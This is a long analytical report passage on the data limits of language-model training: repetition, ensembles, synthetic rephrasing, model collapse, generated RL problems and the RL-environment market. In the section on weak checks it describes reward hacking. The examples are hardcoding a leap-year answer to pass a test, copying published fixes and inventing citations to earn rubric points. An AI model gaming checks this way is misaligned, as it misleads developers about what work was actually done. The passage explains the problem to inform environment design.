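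The most detailed measurements come from *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, September 2026), which compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on different amounts of new text. For example, if a model that reads 1 billion tokens four times does as well as one that reads 2.5 billion new tokens once, the 3 billion repeated tokens are worth 1.5 billion new ones, or half a new token each.

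In their main experiments, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after roughly this many passes:

2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

Token counts here include repeats. The formula gives between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and about eight at 100. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' fitted law, the average value would reach one half only after about 25 passes.

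Larger models benefit from fewer passes over the same text. When Chai and Xiong trained models on 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. After 32 passes, the models with 1 and 2 billion parameters did worse than after a single pass, while the three smallest models showed no clear decline even after 64. When the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of passes over web text stayed near four at every size. Whether forty passes help or harm therefore depends on the amount of text per parameter.

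They summarise the cost of repetition, compared with the same amount of new text, as follows:

extra loss = 0.0203 × ((passes − 1) × N / U)^1.07

The result is in bits per byte, the average prediction error for each byte of text. At 20 training tokens per parameter, four passes over the data correspond to 5 different tokens per parameter, so the term in the outer brackets is 3/5 and the extra loss is about 0.01. With 16 passes, there are only 1.25 different tokens per parameter and the extra loss is about 0.29, about 25 times as much.

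The type of text and the order of the repeats also matter. A small model trained on code from GitHub was much worse after its sixteenth pass than at its best, while one trained on books did not get worse. Repeats should be far apart, because training on each portion of the text many times in a row, instead of going through the whole collection again, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

These results hardly affect the estimate of 300 trillion tokens. If a developer stops when repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, Chai and Xiong's formula implies that repetition multiplies the text by about 3.3 at 20 tokens per parameter and 4.6 at 100. Both figures are within the range of 3 to 5 that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. The results do rule out stretching the text much further with dozens of passes, at least for ordinary training methods.

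The training method can greatly change how many passes over the data work best. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model with 146 million parameters did best with 59 passes over 100 million tokens, whereas a formula that Chai and Xiong fitted to their runs gives about four. Chai and Xiong trained without the usual protections against overfitting and say that the formula's constants may change with other methods.

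### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation means any method that discourages overfitting. One of the most common is weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at each update to make particular passages harder to memorise.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each made the best number of passes over the text for its size. After they raised the weight decay to about 30 times the usual setting for the largest models, the loss kept falling as the models grew.

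They then trained several models separately from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model overfits in its own way and may learn different patterns, so the average tends to be better than any single model's prediction. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the researchers predicted for a single model of unlimited size.

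The table shows how much less text each method needs than standard training to reach the same loss. A factor of 3.75 means that standard training would need 750 million tokens to reach the loss that the method reaches with 200 million.

| Method | Data-efficiency factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 | Trained model |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 2.29 | Extrapolation |
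| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 | Trained models |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17 | Extrapolation |

These gains are in addition to those from ordinary repetition, because the standard method in the comparison already used the best number of passes. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, found similar factors, and predict that they will persist with more text. If the factor of 5.17 also applied to the whole stock of text, the stock would last about two years longer with compute growing fivefold a year.

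The method needs far too much compute to work that way soon. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is 140 times as large as the Chinchilla-optimal size for 200 million tokens. At the same ratio, 100 trillion tokens of unique text would need five models with 700 trillion parameters each. Training all five for a single pass over the text would take about 2 × 10^30 operations, roughly 4,000 times as many as training Grok 4 took. Weight decay is the more practical part of the method because it adds almost no compute to a run, although its full benefit also requires oversized models.

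The compute needed to run the finished model is easier to reduce. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write text, then trained a single model of 300 million parameters on that text together with the original. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the same size.

Ensembles can also help when researchers train an existing model further on a specialised subject. Kim and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B, using 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the single model used an earlier study's settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone had raised the score from 30.6% to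 34.5%, but Kim and colleagues did not use smaller batches with the full 73 billion.

Researchers have more recently studied how to divide limited compute among larger models, more passes and more ensemble members. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens. With the previous method, which keeps weight decay and the learning rate fixed, the loss reached its minimum at about 10^19 operations and then rose. They derived rules for adjusting both settings to the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of passes, and they added ensembles. With these changes, the loss kept falling up to 10^20 operations, the largest amount they tried. The final loss was more than 0.15 below the previous method's best, which corresponds to a 14% reduction in perplexity, a measure of how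 many equally likely next tokens the model is in effect choosing between. They do not report how much text this gain would save.

Their results suggest that ensembles become worthwhile only when compute is very plentiful relative to text. As a rule of thumb, they recommend training at least two models once compute exceeds 14,000 × U^1.9 operations. This threshold is about 2 × 10^19 operations for U = 100 million tokens. For 100 trillion tokens, it is nearly 6 × 10^30, about 200 times the compute at which the Chinchilla rule would use up the public stock. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so the figure for 100 trillion is very uncertain. If it is even roughly right, ensembles are more useful for small languages and specialised subjects, where text is already scarce, than for postponing a general shortage.

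### "Peak data" and what followed

In late 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that the world had reached "peak data". Elon Musk claimed soon afterwards that AI developers had exhausted all human data for training. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes both claims and rejects them.

Musk's claim doesn't fit the estimates of how much text exists. The largest disclosed training sets of 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable public text. The claim is more plausible if it is limited to the best text or to particular subjects. Developers choose the best text first, so the rest may be worth less than its volume suggests, and the 100 trillion estimate adjusts for quality only crudely. The estimate is also a poor guide to any particular subject, since text on advanced mathematics or rare programming languages could run out long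 before text in general does.

The claims also led people to expect progress to slow, but it did not. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a November 2026 update, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, so the period covers almost exactly the time since the "peak data" claims.

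The steady rise doesn't prove that text was plentiful, because other inputs grew at the same time. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases 25-fold in two years, and some of it can go into larger models or more passes over the same text. Developers also expanded RL, which needs no new human prose, and supplemented human text with text written by models. Reasoning models improve their answers by using more compute for each question. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year as methods improve, partly because newer methods make better use of data.

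A shortage of text could even have encouraged some of these changes, since a company that expects less from additional text has more reason to invest in RL. The index would have risen in either case. The results of base models, which have had no RL, would differ under the two explanations. If text were already limiting progress, new base models would improve more slowly than is normal for the compute spent on them, and their developers would be making more passes over the same text. Checking this requires the number of distinct tokens and passes for each model, which companies seldom publish for their largest models.

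## Text written by models and problems generated by programs

Training on the same text more than a few times adds little, so developers also use models to write new training data. This seems to conflict with the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data can't increase the information it carries about the world. If a model learned everything it knows from certain documents, its writing can't contain more information about the world than those documents do.

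Generated data can still help if new information enters from outside the model in training:

- The generator can work from source documents that the model in training has not fully absorbed.
- A stronger model can write the data, as with the distilled solutions in s1.
- A program can check the results. If one of eight attempts at a problem is correct, finding out which one provides three bits of information.
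- A developer can select among many samples, for example by a vote, as Lee and colleagues did with multiplication. A vote adds no outside facts, but it removes many errors.

The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to learn from data. A multiplication table follows from the rules of arithmetic, but pupils still learn from it because they can't work out every product instantly. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, transforming existing data can make it more useful.

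### How rephrasing works

Rephrasing gives a model the same facts in different words. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on an open model with a trillion parameters, describes the procedure for factual text:

1. Split a long document into short passages, because models tend to lose details when they rewrite a long text all at once.
2. Have a language model rewrite the passages in order, with prompts that ask for different styles and perspectives. The model sees the surrounding context, which keeps the text coherent.
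3. Join the rewritten passages.
4. Check that the new text has the same meaning as the original.

For mathematics, the developers rewrote documents in the style of study notes and translated material from other languages into English.

One experiment compared rephrasing text with repeating it by training an early version of a model on encyclopedia text and testing it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

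| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Training on ten different rephrased versions of the text gave a score 5.2 points higher than ten passes over the original. Ten passes over a single rephrased version gave 3.6 of those points, so most of the gain came from something other than variety, perhaps clearer writing. The experiment didn't compare rephrasing with adding new documents, so it can't show how much human text the rephrasing replaced.

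The developers rephrased each large collection at most twice for the full training set of 15.5 trillion tokens. They describe scaling synthetic data further as an open research problem, because generated text may contain factual errors and the method may not work in every subject.

### Textbooks written by models

Microsoft's phi models, which first appeared in 2023, popularized training on new textbook-style text written by a model, rather than on rewritten documents. The idea was that a small model would learn more per token from clear explanations and exercises than from ordinary web pages.

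Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They drew random keywords from web pages to cover a wide range of topics, then prompted Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write chapters on those topics for different audiences. The chapters included definitions, examples and often exercises, and averaged about 450 tokens.

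A textbook made this way has no source document to keep it accurate. The keyword supplies only a topic, and the facts come from what the model learned in training. Kang and colleagues write that the developers of Phi-4, a later model in the series, reported that synthetic data particularly helped reasoning, but acknowledged weak factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts.

### Mixing ratios

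Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on human writing from a range of sources. The table compares each training set with unfiltered web text.

| Training text | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No better than web text |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, with large training sets |
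| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models and small training sets, and it rose with scale.

Rephrased text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model worked better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement. For text rewritten in an encyclopedic style, the 70-billion-parameter model was consistently worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. This suggests that rephrasing does more than pass on the generator's knowledge, because otherwise text from the largest model should have worked best.

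The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates what a developer would gain. Unfiltered web text is a weak baseline, and rewriting it in clear English has some of the same benefits as filtering it. The advantage of synthetic text also seemed to shrink as models grew, and the largest model in the study was tiny by commercial standards.

### Gains over repetition

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. It uses the setting of the earlier study of pretraining with unlimited compute, in which a model with 300 million parameters learns from 200 million tokens of filtered web text. The baseline, which already used the best number of passes over the data and strong weight decay, had a loss of 3.55.

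Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote each of the 164,000 documents as an encyclopedia article, up to 32 times. Mixing these versions with the originals reduced the loss to 3.41. The baseline would have needed 1.48 times as much human text to reach that loss. Average accuracy on three simple tests rose by 5%. Generating more than 32 versions of each document seemed unlikely to help much.

Making the documents much longer raised the factor further. Joining all the rephrased versions of a document, with the original last, raised it from 1.48 to 1.64. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting short explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80. With longer documents, the model could train for about five times as many steps before it overfitted.

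These gains are modest for the amount of text generated. The rephrased articles averaged 708 tokens, so 32 versions of every document contain about 3.7 billion tokens. They replaced about 96 million tokens of new human text, or one token for every 39 generated. The inserted explanations did better, replacing about one token for every 14 generated.

If a factor of 1.8 applied to the whole stock of public text, it would postpone exhaustion by about nine months, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. It may not apply, because the generator in this experiment had learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens the smaller model received, so some of the gain could be distillation. No generator exists that has access to more text than the whole public stock.

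Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think distillation isn't the whole explanation. The gain was larger for a student five times the size, although a stronger student should gain less from the same teacher. In other work they cite, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own rephrasings of documents improved its factual recall. But the larger student was still much smaller than its teacher and had been trained on far less text. Pretraining a capable generator on the same limited text as the student would settle the question, but they considered it too expensive.

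Rephrasing also lowered the estimated loss of an unlimited ensemble of models by at least 0.12, while text that a model wrote without a source document brought no such improvement. This fits the idea that the useful information comes from the source documents or the stronger generator.

Developers can train a strong model without model-written text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human writing and code, twice as many as Llama 3. Its developers used no text from language models in pretraining and tried to remove it from the material they collected. After reinforcement learning (RL), the model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. Microsoft AI argues that abilities copied from other models are a poor basis for long RL runs, but it's impossible to tell from the score alone whether model-written text would have helped.

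### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality that builds up when each new model trains on the output of earlier ones. The best-known study is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov and colleagues. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises the main concern as a loss of diversity and of the distribution's tails, its rarest material.

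A bell curve is enough to show the effect. Draw M numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw M numbers from the new distribution, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/M. If the original variance is σ², then:

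expected variance after n rounds = σ² × (1 − 1/M)^n

With M = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds. In the median run, about 13% remains, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. The mean also drifts from its original value, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Later rounds can't correct these errors because the original numbers are no longer available.

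In text, the tails of the distribution are rare words, facts and opinions. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions a fact. A random sample of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of omitting it. If it is omitted, a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on.

Sampling error shrinks as M grows. With M = 10,000, the variance would take about 10,000 rounds to fall to 37% of its original value. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes two other sources of error in language models that a larger sample doesn't remove: the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model. Collapse can therefore appear within a few generations.

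### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse depends on discarding the original human data. Developers can instead keep that data and add generated data to it.

A simplified example shows why this helps. Keep the variance fixed at σ² and refit only the mean, using M new numbers in each round. If new numbers replace the old ones, every round adds an expected squared error of σ²/M, so the total after n rounds is n × σ²/M. If the numbers accumulate, those added in round k make up only 1/k of the data, so they add an error of only σ²/(M × k²). The total is:

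(σ²/M) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its first-round value with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

According to *Screening Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) showed that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Papers also disagree on what share of the data must be real. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively in a Gaussian model. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds, in an experiment with another kind of generative model, that the distribution continues to drift when 10% of each round's data is real and new. Kang and colleagues cite a study in which a training set with only 1% synthetic data caused a small language model to collapse.

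Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion human tokens and adds 1 trillion generated ones. By this definition, the model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on 2 trillion human tokens, even if it does better than one trained on the original trillion. But a developer who has run out of human text cares about whether adding generated text improves the model. Kim and colleagues' rephrased text did, though far less than an equal amount of human text would have.

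Kang and colleagues tested a single generation of synthetic data at larger scale. They saw no decline from training on rephrased text, but mixtures containing synthetic textbooks sometimes had the higher losses that the theory predicts. Their experiments didn't measure the effect of many generations.

The practical risk depends on who controls the data. A developer who generates text can keep the original text, check the output and train each new model from the same starting point. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), for example, the developer selects a small share of the generated questions, has a strong labeller answer them, and fine-tunes the same base model each round on all the labelled data so far. These safeguards are harder to apply to web pages of unknown origin. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume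 a developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text or has correct labels.

### Problems that get harder as the model improves

For some problems, a program can write the question and check the answer. Such problems don't run out, but those in a fixed range of difficulty can stop being useful as the model improves. In RL, a problem contributes nothing if the model's attempts all succeed or all fail.

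For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 problem generators by hand. Each consists of a question template, a program that fills it in at a chosen level of difficulty, and a program that checks answers. In the sorting task, for example, a higher level means a longer list of numbers. The tasks also include Sudoku, finding routes through networks, and problems adapted from programming competitions, which the model must solve without running code.

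Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A program can create a calculus problem without integrating anything, by differentiating a function and asking the model to recover the original. Similarly, it can create a Sudoku by hiding cells in a completed grid.

The difficulty rises separately for each task:

1. Start at level 0, the easiest.
2. Draw problems evenly from the current range of levels, and record the model's accuracy at the highest one.
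3. After enough attempts, add a harder level if that accuracy is at least 90%.
4. Once the range reaches a set width, drop the easiest level whenever a harder one is added.

Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with fixed ranges on sorting and multiplication. When the fixed range was easy, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning. When it was very wide, most problems were too hard. The best range also varied across tasks. After 400 updates on 256 tasks, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12 between tasks.

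The number of training tasks mattered as well as their difficulty. The researchers held back 50 tasks for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Models trained on more tasks always did better on the held-out ones. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so this improvement came from the variety of tasks rather than the number of problems.

### Transfer to ordinary tests

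The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 generated tasks raised its average on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the original problems added only 0.49 points.

This shows that new kinds of problem helped a model that had exhausted its old ones, but not that generated problems are better than new human ones. A second experiment comes closer to testing that. Zeng and colleagues took a model with no previous RL on reasoning and trained one copy on the 400 generated tasks and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The copy trained on the generated tasks scored about 2 points higher on average. Much of that lead came from programming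 and logic, which DeepMath-103K didn't target, and the two copies did about equally well on AIME.

Zeng and colleagues describe their tasks as cheaper than DeepMath-103K, which took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. But that comparison leaves out the cost of the considerable expert labour that went into the 400 generators.

### When a model writes the generators

In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do most of that work. They gave it about 100 topics, such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation", and asked for eight tasks on each. For every task, it wrote code to generate problems, turn them into questions and check answers. A language model then reviewed the code and questions, and tasks that failed were revised and reviewed again. The researchers then had Claude attempt the problems and discarded tasks whose higher difficulty levels weren't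 reliably harder. This left 418 of the roughly 800 tasks.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 problems from these tasks. The table shows its accuracy without worked examples in the prompt. BBEH is a harder successor to BBH, the collection of reasoning tasks.

| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BBEH | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 14.0 |

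The two mathematics tests are the better evidence of transfer, because many of the topics came from looking at one problem from each part of BBH. Part of the BBH gain seems to be elicitation. With three worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model scored 70.4% and the trained model 73.2%, so its advantage fell from 9.3 points to 2.8. On BBEH, always giving the most common answer to each kind of task would score 13.1%, only slightly less than the trained model.

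He and colleagues also tested whether programs supplied better rewards than Claude's own answers. The trained model scored 75.2% on BBH when code written by Claude checked its answers, and 68.8% when the answer key came from Claude solving the problems in words. On BBEH, the difference was only 0.3 points. Training on more kinds of task also helped, though less consistently than in RLVE. With about 16,000 problems in total, the model scored 75.2% on BBH when they covered 400 tasks, 69.9% with 100 and 71.2% with 25.

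Zeng and colleagues had less success generating problems automatically. In their early trials, strong models often wrote ambiguous questions or unreliable checkers, and struggled to design problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. The two findings are compatible, since He and colleagues had to discard almost half of the tasks and used a much stronger model than the one they were training.

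### Self-play

Self-play systems don't use a stronger model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model both propose and solve programming exercises. The model might write a short program and an input, then try to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer. In other exercises, the model has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The proposer gets a higher reward for exercises that the solver usually fails but sometimes gets right, so their difficulty should rise with the model's ability.

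New information comes from running the programs. The results can show that the model's prediction was wrong, but not whether an exercise is worth learning from, so the model may keep proposing variations on programs it already knows. If the model also writes the checker, a faulty problem or checker rewards wrong answers, which Zeng and colleagues cite as a reason for building their tasks by hand.

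It is uncertain how long such improvement can last. *SynthSentry* cites studies in which gains from self-improvement later reversed or reached a limit. Even in programming, therefore, a model could stop improving despite an unlimited supply of exercises.

### Knowledge that generators can't supply

Problem generators work best where fixed rules determine the answer. Training on their problems can make a model apply those rules more reliably, but the generators can't produce facts that don't follow from the rules. No program can work out from first principles what happened last week, how a new drug affects patients, or which exceptions a company makes to its written procedures. Someone has to observe or record these things before a model can learn them.

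Rephrasing can repeat such facts in more training text once a document contains them, but it can't add what the collection lacks. Kang and colleagues found that words common in the test texts but rare in training, including some Danish and Turkish ones, caused unusually high losses. Rewriting English pages in better English would not add those words.

For tasks that depend on judgement, such as writing a short story or a research report, a program can generate endless requests but has no rule for deciding which response is good. People still have to supply that standard, as preferences, examples or written criteria. Zeng and colleagues leave these tasks to future work, noting that even the difficulty of such tasks is hard to control.

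## Tasks written by experts and simulated workplaces

For work that no program can judge, such as a sales presentation or a contract, developers pay professionals in the field to set tasks and define success. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, explain that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but reinforcement learning (RL) has no comparable collection of tasks, so people have to build most of them from scratch.

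Developers buy scoring rubrics, RL environments and expert-written problems with worked solutions. A rubric lists criteria for grading work that has no single right answer, and a person or a model awards points for each criterion. An RL environment is a simulated setting with tasks and an automatic check of success. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit finance professionals, doctors, lawyers and other experts, usually for at least three months, to write the tasks and criteria and sometimes to grade the model's answers. More than 35 start-ups specialise in RL environments.

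### The parts of an environment

Barber and Denain, who studied this market for Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, give the example of fixing a bug in a software project. An environment for this task has four parts:

1. **Starting state:** a copy of the project's files from a particular moment, on a computer with the software needed to run them. Some of the project's tests fail because of the bug.
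2. **Task:** a written instruction to fix the bug.
3. **Tools:** the actions open to the model, such as editing files and running commands.
4. **Check:** a program that runs the tests when the model has finished and gives a reward if they pass.

Some simulated workplaces are copies of office software, with starting files, a task and a way to check the result. In a copy of Excel, the model might start with raw sales data and have to build a table of revenue by region, which a program compares with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Work without a reference solution is often graded with a rubric. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire management consultants and designers to write the criteria for a good presentation.

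Coding environments are easier to produce in bulk because the history of a software project already contains bugs and their fixes. According to Kourabi and Patel, the coding benchmark SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 public projects. A change qualified only if at least one test failed without it, all the failing tests passed with it, and no other test stopped working. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the proposed changes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from public projects to train its V3.2 model. To get more tasks, vendors buy private code from companies, and researchers add new bugs to working programs.

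### How a weak check teaches cheating

The SWE-rebench checks establish that a task has a solution and that the tests detect the original bug, but not that the tests detect every wrong fix. Suppose a calendar program miscounts the days in leap years, and the only test checks the length of February 2024. A model can pass by making the program return 29 only when the year is 2024, which leaves the calendar wrong for 2028.

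Models also find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention models that search for a published solution, or that read the fix in the project's later history because the task's builder forgot to remove it.

RL strengthens cheating because the update depends only on the reward. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 2% of its attempts, cheats successfully in 6% and fails in 92%. In the earlier example of Li and Liu's formula, training multiplied the ratio of rewarded to failed answers by about 148. With the same multiplier, the model would end up solving the task honestly 23% of the time, cheating 70% and failing 7%, for a measured pass rate of 93%. If it had started with an honest success rate of 0.1% and the same 6% cheating rate, it would end up cheating 89% of the time and solving the task honestly only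 1.5%. A weak check therefore does the most damage on hard tasks, where honest successes are rare.

Builders can cut off internet access, delete the project's later history and add tests that the model can't see. Each of these measures blocks only a known way of cheating, and one founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a check robust. Rubrics have similar weaknesses. If a rubric gives points for citing sources but nobody opens them, the model can earn those points with invented citations.

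### What limits the supply of good tasks

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI companies and leading developers, half by phone or video call and half in writing. The interviewees are anonymous, and many sell environments, which gives them a reason to predict growth. Their complaints about quality are more credible because such complaints reflect badly on their own industry.

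Mathematics and coding came first. Coding is still in high demand, but one interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking. The main new area is routine office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and preparing slides. One founder expected demand for it to "explode" because the work is valuable and easy to measure. Several interviewees also expected longer tasks that involve more than one program. In an example from Kourabi and Patel, a model midway through a coding task receives a change request in a copy of Slack.

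The interviewees had less trouble finding experts than managing them. Contractors may have a language model write their tasks, and a company needs knowledgeable supervisors to notice. One researcher also said that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

A task's difficulty also has to suit the model. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never solves may be impossible, unless another expert has solved it without seeing the answer. At a pass rate of 2.5%, a group of eight attempts has an 18% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has an 80% chance. One interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model can't yet solve, since they may become learnable later, and dropping tasks once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts.

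Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve. ChinaTalk observes that this gives vendors a reason to sell each environment to as many customers as possible before it loses its value.

### Prices and spending

Prices vary with the complexity of the product and the number of tasks.

| Product | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
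| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely | Barber and Denain |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

A more expensive task can save money if it is more reliable, because the developer also pays for the computing power to train on each task, including faulty ones. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment company, of about $2,400 in compute per task. If a quarter of $200 tasks are faulty, each working one costs $2,600 / 0.75, or about $3,470, including compute. A reliable $1,000 task costs $3,400 including compute. This comparison leaves out any harm from training on the faulty tasks.

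The best-known figure for spending on environments comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Even if Anthropic went ahead, it would have spent far more on computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Half of a $1 billion annual budget would be about 8% of that $5.93 billion.

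Mercor sells several kinds of expert work, including evaluation. Its chief executive said in July 2026 that revenue was running at $2 billion a year, twice the rate of four months earlier, as Outlook Business reports in *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills. A financial document obtained by The Information lists revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to a July 2026 summary by the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi. That amounts to about $560 million from AI developers in six months. ChinaTalk estimates that American vendors also sell roughly $500 million worth of data to Chinese developers.

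### Whether every field needs its own tasks

When Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026, at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive argued that better models increase the demand for specialised knowledge (Foody, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). If he is right, progress in law, medicine or accounting depends on a supply of new expert tasks in each field. But the tasks may only speed up progress that broader training would have produced anyway. High spending on expert tasks fits both explanations, because a company might pay a great deal to get a few months ahead of its competitors.

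A developer could test whether expert tasks are necessary or only save time by training two copies of a model with the same compute, giving one expert accounting tasks and the other only general tasks. If accounting requires its own tasks, the copy without them should stay behind even as general training continues. If the tasks only save time, it should catch up. The developer could also test both copies on law, without buying any legal tasks. If the copy trained on accounting scored higher than the other, that would show that expertise bought in one field helps in another. A rise in both copies' law scores would not show this, since general training could explain it.

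Outsiders can't make this comparison for commercial models, because developers keep most of their task purchases private. Developers also tend to buy tasks in fields where results are valuable and easy to check, and models might have improved faster in those fields anyway.

The evidence suggests that training in one field helps only to a limited extent in others. Kourabi and Patel attribute models' improved handling of spreadsheets and slides directly to additional RL. Chetan Rane, who is in charge of environments at the data company Scale AI, says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that some generalisation occurs but has "fundamental limitations". He also sees models diverging as their developers concentrate on different kinds of work. Rane's company profits if every field needs its own tasks, but Xi and colleagues also found that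 their agents improved little outside the environment they had trained in.

There is also evidence for broader training. Zeng and colleagues found that training on a wider variety of generated tasks improved results on tasks the model wasn't trained on, and in Yin and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics improved conversation. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs, but they believe that OpenAI used the same base model from o1 to the GPT-5 series, so its gains came from later training. OpenAI also greatly increased the compute it used for RL, so those gains don't show whether the tasks it bought were essential.

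A field may also need expert tasks only once. After one developer trains a model to make good slides, others can fine-tune their models on its output. ChinaTalk notes that a developer who waits long enough can use a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to produce the slides, or even the environment, instead of buying from a vendor. A company that catches up this way would still depend on expert tasks that someone else bought, even if it seems to have managed without them.

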